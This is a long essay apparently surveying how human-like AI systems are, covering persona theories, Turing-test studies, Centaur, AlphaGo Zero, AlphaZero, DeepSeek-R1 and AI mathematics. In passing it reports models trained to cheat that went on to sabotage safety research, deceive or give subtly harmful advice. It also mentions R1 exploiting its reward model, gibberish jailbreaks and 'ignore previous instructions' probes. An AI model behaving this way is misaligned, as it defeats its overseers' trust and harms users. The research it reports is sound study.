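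Training a model to cheat doesn't always make it malicious in other ways, however. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. But Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive without giving any malicious answers to the 44 questions. Knowing that the Assistant cheats evidently isn't enough to predict what else it will do.

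### Behaviour that no character would show

Assistants sometimes behave unlike any person, real or fictional. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at mathematics, and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the sum correctly, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can also make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

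Marks and colleagues call this "complicating evidence" and attribute it to the network, as author, instead of the Assistant, as character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature. Similarly, a network that can't count letters can't write an Assistant that counts them correctly. On their account, the gibberish interferes with the network much as getting a novelist drunk would interfere with the novel.

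This is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour can count as a failed attempt at a human-like character. It also means that even if the model is entirely correct, it predicts only human-like intentions, not human-like mistakes.

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals, and the Assistant is only a mask. At the other, the network runs the character like a computer's operating system and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might switch between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies about what it knows, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switches,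 every character is honest and quite human, but the system as a whole deceives its users in a way that no single person could.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't the Assistant's. A user announces a coin toss. On heads, Claude will get a simple problem about dice, and on tails, it will have to help poison a city's water supply. The model then has to continue the *user's* message, which breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, its base model gave heads and tails roughly equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. This could mean that the network has acquired preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, and Marks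 and colleagues don't think such results settle which is true.

### Tests since February 2026

Later studies mostly support the claim that the characters come from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect the emotional content of a text as accurately from a base model's internal activity as from a post-trained model's. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a small open model, and found that the internal directions that control traits such as evil appeared early and stayed stable for the rest of pretraining.

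*Story Imprinting* (2026) directly tested the influence of human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Another AI model then played users in ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned model. The Assistant never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model fine-tuned only on harmless stories.

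The Assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant mostly copied the helpful characters. It also copied people from Yale or Cambridge more than otherwise identical people from less prestigious universities. The researchers suggest that an assistant copies whoever it most resembles. If so, the model represents the Assistant as something like a graduate of an elite university, though nobody had told it that the Assistant was one.

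The researchers think that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. They don't explain the conflict in detail, but one is easy to see. The Assistant wrote the stories because a user had asked for them, so writing about a saboteur is little evidence that the Assistant is one. By the reasoning that explains inoculation prompting, the stories should have had little effect. The results fit the broader claim, that assistants get their traits from human characters, better than they fit the proposed mechanism. Training may strengthen the link between a type of character and a behaviour, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

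The resulting character need not resemble any particular person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended. Such an assistant could have only human-like traits but combine them in a way no human does.

### Passing as a person

Turing's game measures how human-like a model can be in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 126 students and 158 online workers play it in five-minute rounds. A machine won if the interrogator judged it to be the person, so a machine that was indistinguishable from a person would win half its games.

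Every language model received the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also received a persona, that of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. The persona came with instructions to use some slang, leave out apostrophes and full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o without the persona and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Over 1,023 games, the machines won as follows:

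| Machine | Against students | Against online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the actual humans were. Without it, the same model lost most of its games, even though it was trying to pass. Presumably, post-training had left it with a manner that people recognised as an assistant's, while pretraining had given it the ability to write like a teenager when a prompt described one. The researchers had to choose that description carefully, and used the best of five prompts they had tried beforehand.

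The test measures a narrow kind of likeness. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often based their decisions on style, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The interrogators who did best said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. The researchers also delayed each message to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type, much as one Loebner program corrected its own typing errors at human speed.

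Jones and Bergen accept that superficial tricks may have helped the machine, but argue that tricks can't be the whole explanation because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a good argument for conversations of about eight messages, though they acknowledge that longer games, expert interrogators or a reward for correct answers might change the result. They describe the game as a test of human-likeness, not directly of intelligence. One of the most reliable signs that a player was human was not knowing something an AI would know.

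### A model trained to predict people's choices

Centaur is one of the few models whose developers aimed directly for human-like behaviour across a wide range of tasks. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. The fine-tuning added only 0.15% to the model's parameters and took about five days on a single processor.

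They then tested the model on people whose sessions it had not seen. The average loss per choice, calculated in the same way as the loss behind perplexity, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Llama came close to the psychologists' models without any training on the experiments, presumably because of what it had learned from ordinary text.

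Centaur also did well on some new experiments. It had learned from a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it could predict people's choices in a version with magic carpets. It could also predict people's responses in logical reasoning tasks, though none of its 160 training experiments had involved logical reasoning. It predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%, so it had not just become good at predicting every kind of player. Training also made its internal activity a better predictor of human brain activity, though it had not been trained for that.

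Critics doubt that any of this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where it did best. The researchers replaced the instructions for each task with an order to press J every time. A person who followed that order would make completely different choices from the original participants, but Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the psychologists' models did. On two of the tasks, it did so even when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. It had apparently learned patterns in how people's choices follow one another, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. But it did worse in these conditions than with the correct instructions, so it wasn't ignoring the instructions entirely.

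In other tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A critique called *Centaur*, whose subtitle calls the system a model without a theory, objects that it lacks even the most basic limits of human thinking and therefore behaves implausibly when an experiment changes slightly. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that the same method would work for almost any data with some regularity.

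These objections seem strong against Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less if Centaur is only a measure of behavioural resemblance, but they still show how much that resemblance depends on the situation. Training on human choices made the model's predictions more human in experiments like those psychologists usually run, but did so less reliably in unusual ones.

### What the aim explains and what the data explain

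If pretraining data make a model human-like, what developers do to it afterwards should matter. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* by comparing base models with their post-trained versions, so that each pair shared the same pretraining data. They enlarged their collection of experiments to 208,000 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and tested three families of open models.

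In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's choices better than its further-trained version. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These are small effects, so most of the resemblance survived. But the gap has been growing. In the Qwen family, it was 0.02 and 0.04 in two earlier generations, then 0.13, then 0.16 in the latest. The base models meanwhile became better at predicting people's choices from one generation to the next, whereas Oh and Schuler found that larger models were worse at predicting reading times.

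This is probably because people reason with shortcuts and biases, while post-training rewards correct answers. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The study compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, where people return favours and take revenge, the base models beat their post-trained counterparts by nearly ten to one. In single-round games, where people come closer to the textbook solution, the post-trained models did better.

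Both studies measured how well a model predicts people's behaviour, which isn't quite the same as how human-like its own behaviour is. An assistant can have a recognisably human character and still predict the average participant in an experiment poorly, as many humans do. In the study by Binz and colleagues, telling a model a participant's age, education and nationality hardly helped it predict that person's responses. A persona that convinces an interrogator for five minutes may therefore be weak evidence of how a real 19-year-old would choose.

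Developers want an assistant that is polite, helpful and right, and this explains which human-like traits they encourage and which they remove. The training data explain much better than that aim does why an assistant would mention its ancestors or panic during a video game, and why Llama could predict people's choices before anyone had trained it to. Measured by the correlation *r*, better pretraining has so far tended to make models' choices more human-like, while post-training for correct answers has made them slightly less so. Further training can also increase the resemblance, as it did with Centaur, but Centaur's developers had to make human choices the target.

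Changing the data would therefore change the resemblance even if every test stayed the same. For example, developers could change which characters appear in the human writing. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A hundred short stories were enough to change how GPT-4.1 responded to insults.

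One reader of the persona selection post imagined replacing human writing altogether, by training a language model on the writing of an alien civilisation. The reader bet that this model would have more in common with our language models than ours have with people. Like ours, it would produce a whole program in one go without getting tired, and begin each session with no memory of the last. Another reader replied that chemistry would be the same in both bodies of text, but that only a model trained on human writing could predict how a human would judge a moral dilemma. They may both be right, because the first was thinking mainly of how such systems operate and the second of what they have learned about people. If so, the alien model would share many of our models' abilities and much of how they work internally, but would lack the features that make an assistant seem like a person.

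A growing share of the text that models learn from is by or about earlier AI systems. Marks and colleagues say that information about previous chatbots appears to influence the characters of current ones, and that future models may build on an established idea of what an AI assistant is like. Assistants could then come to resemble earlier assistants more and people less, without any developer deciding that they should. Data from industrial sensors or genomes would contain no characters for a model to imitate, and a system that learns a game purely by trial and error needs no human examples. The first premise, that humans are the only high-level intelligence anyone knows, helps explain why today's assistants are human-like, but mainly because humans had written all the text available for models to learn from.

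## What happens when systems learn by trial and error instead of from human examples?

A model that learns to predict human writing gets a better score the more closely it matches what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward this resemblance, because a working program or a won game gets the same score however the system arrived at it.

Suppose people solve a certain kind of problem by a familiar method 90% of the time and by an unusual one 10% of the time. The familiar method works in 60% of cases and the unusual one in 80%. A perfect imitator would use each method as often as people do. A simple form of reinforcement learning would then, in every round, multiply the probability of each method by its success rate and rescale the results to add up to 100%:

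| | Familiar method | Unusual method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | 90% | 10% | 62% |
| After 10 rounds | 34% | 66% | 73% |
| After 20 rounds | 3% | 97% | 79% |

This rule doesn't penalise the familiar method for being human. If that method had worked better, the system would have ended up using it even more often than people do. The sign of *r*, the correlation between scores and human-likeness, therefore depends on how good the human method is compared with the others the system tries. If the imitator gave a third method a probability of exactly zero, the system would never try it, so its probability would stay at zero however well it would have worked.

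### Go with and without human games

Go is the clearest case because DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without human examples. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory, and the rules determine who wins.

AlphaGo started by imitating people but could still depart from them. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and a search program used both to look ahead. In March 2016 this system beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) treats that move as a prominent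 example of knowledge that only a machine had.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and a network with random connection strengths, so it began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, the system explored possible continuations 1,600 times, which took about 0.4 seconds and usually found a better move than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves this search favoured and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Training continued for 4.9 million games over about three days.

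AlphaGo Zero then played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, and won them all. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result alone doesn't show that human games had held the older system back. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught one predicted 49.0%. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and overtook the human-trained one in less than 24 hours of training. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method and network design, but started from human games and relied partly on features that people had designed.

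Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but their figures also show that the two had much in common. A Go position often offers hundreds of legal moves, so a random choice would rarely match a professional's. AlphaGo Zero's network had never seen a human game, yet it chose the professional's move about half the time, nine-tenths as often as the network trained on human games. The larger and stronger version matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but this comparison provides no evidence that a stronger player must be less human-like.

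AlphaGo Zero's training also partly resembled human learning. After three hours, it greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. It later discovered corner sequences that professionals play, but eventually came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was also surprisingly late to master ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn. Humans and AlphaGo Zero probably share some moves for the same reason that gulls and aircraft share a wing shape. The rules of Go reward those moves whoever plays them, so both find them.

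### Chess ideas that people did not have

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, and researchers have looked inside it for both human and unfamiliar ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for human ideas. They tried to reproduce measures that chess players and programmers use, such as king safety, each as a weighted sum of the network's activity. For many of the measures, this worked on positions that had not been used to choose the weights. The relative piece values estimated from the network's judgements also settled close to those that players commonly accept.

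A successful reconstruction shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Some of the matches also weakened with further training. A conventional chess program's measure of threats at first became easier to predict from the network's activity, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Language models similarly get better and then worse at predicting reading times.

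AlphaZero's opening moves also developed differently from those of human players, becoming less varied during training while human play became more varied over time. At the start of training, the network gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. After a million training steps, its choices were about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. In recorded human games from before 1800, players overwhelmingly moved the king's pawn two squares, and their choices were only slightly more varied than if everyone had played the same move. By the end of the twentieth century, human choices were about as varied as an even choice among nearly four moves. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, whereas AlphaZero's include its weak play early in training.

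AlphaZero doesn't always develop the same habits when it is trained again. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two training runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and two other runs did the same for the other. Evidently, chess can be mastered in different styles, so learning it doesn't lead to a single human or machine style.

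Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred from inferior lines. They treated each direction as a candidate for a new chess concept.

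The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves, could learn it from examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from grandmasters' games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that called for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

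| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the enemy king. In one continuation, this allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the reasoning. Another of AlphaZero's plans was described as "not natural".

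The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. There was no comparison group, so they may just have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think that players of this calibre already do so. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It shows that a machine can, without human help, find ideas that are new to people but that people can understand. It doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's ideas are like this, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had already learned. The rejected candidates may have included useless ideas, familiar ones, and some that no person could follow.

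*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, speculates about why AlphaZero plays differently from people. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, that limit which moves they consider. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it plays as if the opponent will find the best reply, whereas a person in a drawn position may complicate matters in the hope that the opponent goes wrong. People who are winning also often simplify the position to finish sooner, but AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins.

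Some of these differences come from the conditions under which AlphaZero learned, which developers could change. If they penalised long games or had the system practise against fallible opponents, its play might become more human-like without any human examples. This would fit Yuret's suggestion that machines will come to resemble people if they work under similar limits.

### A language model without worked examples

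In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar experiment with a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspected that human examples of reasoning hold a model back, because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model could usefully learn. So they created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it how to reason.

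For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program checked the final results, and the training rule compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. All four correct answers get the same +1.73, whether the reasoning reads like a textbook or like nothing a person would write. (A separate reward checked only that the model marked off its reasoning from its answer.)

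The model's share of correct answers on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. It learned to write much longer reasoning, up to thousands of words or parts of words per problem. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it stopped to re-examine earlier steps.

These interruptions make the reasoning more like that of a person thinking aloud. One of Newell and Simon's students also went back over a step, which their program could not do. Reinforcement learning brought out this behaviour without anyone programming it, because checking one's work helps models as well as people. The solutions people publish are a tidied version of their thinking, so a model's reasoning may differ from those solutions and still resemble human thinking.

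In other ways, the reasoning became harder for people to follow. DeepSeek describes it as poorly readable, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a solution. The base model had learned mostly from text in these two languages, and nothing in the reward discouraged mixing them. Bilingual people also mix languages, and few people's private notes are easy for others to read. The mixing shows that the model no longer wrote for a reader, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasoned in an alien way.

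### Putting the resemblance back

DeepSeek deliberately restored some of the resemblance to humans in its finished model, DeepSeek-R1. It added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the desired language. If English was wanted and 900 of 1,000 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. In a separate test, this reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

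DeepSeek also had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another model rewrote more of it using these examples as a guide, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but R1 more often wrote "I", which users found more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They attribute the vivid reasoning mainly to DeepSeek's choices, not to any human-like intelligence the model acquired by itself.

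DeepSeek built R1 in stages from the same base model as R1-Zero and tested it along the way. The last column gives its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers would be preferred to those of another model:

| Model | American competition | Chinese olympiad | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 24.7% |
| R1 after learning from rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% |
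| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 55.8% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 87.6% |

The finished model did slightly better than R1-Zero on the American competition and clearly worse on the Chinese one, but its answers were far more popular. The later stages also taught R1 to write and to follow instructions, so these differences don't show how much performance was lost to readability alone. DeepSeek attributes the low scores in the second row to the small number of rewritten examples. A company might accept a small loss in mathematics in exchange for much more popular answers. A developer could reasonably have released R1-Zero based on the first two columns, but would not have considered it after seeing the third.

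DeepSeek also rewarded R1 using a model that predicted people's preferences. DeepSeek found that if R1 trained on this reward for too long, R1 learned to exploit flaws in the predictions. It therefore limited the reward to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Will experience replace human data?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, expect AI in general to follow the path from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data cannot take systems beyond what people already know, and that learning from experience will overtake learning from human data. Future agents would act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or an exam mark. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought,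 and expect systems to find more efficient ones. If they are right, AI systems could become much less human-like in both their behaviour and their inner workings.

The main counterargument is that today's language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, start from human text. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game because even a game of Go between two players who move at random has a winner. A network that produces random text will practically never solve a competition problem, so all 16 of its answers would earn a reward of zero and the training rule wouldn't favour any of them. Reinforcement learning can only improve a model that already has some chance of success, and language models get that chance from human text.

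DeepSeek accepts this about its own model. The base model had learned from web pages and e-books that contained much mathematics, programming and worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. (Some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so not all the examples were human.) R1-Zero therefore learned without human examples only in its second stage, while AlphaGo Zero used none at any stage.

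But a human starting point doesn't keep a system human-like for ever. In the calculation at the start of this section, a method that people used 10% of the time took over almost completely after 20 rounds. One they used once in ten thousand attempts could also take over, but would take longer. DeepSeek's training slowed such changes by penalising the model for moving too far from a reference copy. But the team replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty set no fixed limit on how far the model could eventually move.

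Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated some 100 million more, which suggests that human examples can become a small share of what a system learns from. But in the open language models that Binz and colleagues studied, training for reasoning had only slightly reduced the models' ability to predict people's choices. How far a system departs from people probably depends on how long it learns by trial and error and how much the task allows methods that people don't use.

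The answer also depends on whether developers can find a reliable way to score the system's work. DeepSeek could check mathematics and code automatically but had no comparable test for writing, so it used human examples there and only a little reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's measurable results might fill some of these gaps. For example, heart rate can show whether a training plan improved someone's fitness. It's harder to think of a measure of a good condolence letter other than the recipient's reaction. For such tasks, even a system that learned entirely from experience would learn what people respond to.

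### Does a new proof imply an inhuman way of thinking?

Mathematical work can be scored reliably, and AI systems have recently produced results in mathematics that no person had found. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many small constraints. Such a puzzle might be a long list of statements like "*y* is 3 more than *x*", with the numbers arranged on a clock face so that the first follows the last. Choosing a value for *x* settles the value of *y*, which may settle the next unknown, and so on. If all the statements can be true together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one unknown and following the consequences. This method fails when a few of the statements must be false.

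According to the conjecture, it is then extremely hard even to distinguish a list in which nearly all the statements can be true together from one in which hardly any can. A proof would settle how well computers can approximate the answers to many practical problems. It would show that even slightly improving on the standard approximations for these problems is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

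The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI system's proof of a conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The system therefore probably didn't copy the central idea from a human paper. But novelty doesn't make the thinking inhuman, since every construction is new when someone first thinks of it, and mathematicians admire people who come up with new ones.

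As with the chess concepts, people could understand other AI results from 2026 even though they had not found the ideas themselves. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Quanta Magazine*'s *Artificial Intelligence* page, the model used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems. One of them gives an example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that mathematicians had long sought. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, calls it "simple, easy-to-describe".

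However, a reader can follow a proof without knowing how its author found it. Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and would accept the same proof from a person, a language model or a program that tried steps at random. OpenAI didn't publish the model's original reasoning for the ten August problems. It instead released a document in which a model reconstructs how each proof came together (Willison, 2026). Such an account may be accurate, but a model's explanation doesn't always match what it did. Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, while its network had done something else.

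The model's failures might reveal more than its proofs about whether it works the way mathematicians do. If it got stuck on the same problems and tried the same unsuccessful approaches first, that would suggest a similar way of working, just as shared mistakes do when people and networks classify pictures. Willison points out that OpenAI hasn't said how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

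## Are today's systems strong and weak where people are?

If seventy years of comparison with people had made AI systems' abilities human-like, the systems would be strong and weak in roughly the same places as people, not just equal to them on average. Nearly everyone who can prove a new theorem can also fold a shirt, but in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, while robots still struggled with laundry.

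### Abilities that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One underlying factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). If two tests correlate at 0.5, only about 1 in 4,000 of the people who score two standard deviations above average on the first will score two or more below average on the second. So a human-like system that excels at mathematics should rarely fail at things most people find simple.

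Krakauer treated language models' benchmark scores like people's test scores. Among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, so models' scores rise together even more closely than people's do. But the models came out one after another, and the later ones were better at almost everything, as teenagers are compared with toddlers. The correlations also compare models only with one another. If every model that gained ten points in mathematics gained one in folding laundry, the two scores would correlate perfectly even if every model were still very bad at folding laundry.

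### Ten abilities, two models

To compare models with people directly, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rated two of OpenAI's models on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. The tasks are adaptations of psychological tests, and a well-educated adult who had mastered every area would score 10 throughout:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
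| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | Recall yesterday's shopping list | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
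| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A few people have had a similar profile. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient known as H.M. kept his above-average intelligence but could form almost no lasting memories of new events. But he still got better at new manual skills with practice, and his condition was unusual enough that researchers studied him for the rest of his life.

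The scores are uneven within single abilities too. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for a group of tasks that includes saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Many children can recognize rhymes before they can read.

The total score depends on how much weight each ability gets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities predates its use on AI, but the weights and the adapted tests are recent choices. If storing memories counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile because a model could reach 90 while scoring zero on storing memories.

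An ordinary average also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which happens only to a limited extent in people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs a person's overall functioning, so it prefers averages that penalise low scores more. With such an average, GPT-5's score falls to roughly 24%.

The list of abilities also favors machines because it leaves out smell, touch and movement, which are among the things people do best and which language models don't do at all. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with a standard one of 16 human abilities and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory ones. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind and not the body.

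In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models had no official scores. Other tests suggest that their abilities are still uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These two scores alone are little evidence of how humanlike the model is, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and most people would score zero on that level of FrontierMath.

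A comparison within one benchmark is slightly better. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on professional tasks from many fields. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment (about 55% to 85%), and lowest in education (less than 25%). The paper attributes this shared ranking partly to training, which includes far more work resembling programming than specialised professional tasks. If so, the two models have similar strengths partly because their developers had similar priorities, and those strengths need not match people's.

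### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these difficult things without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning, he thought, is recent and people aren't especially good at it, so a machine has less to match.

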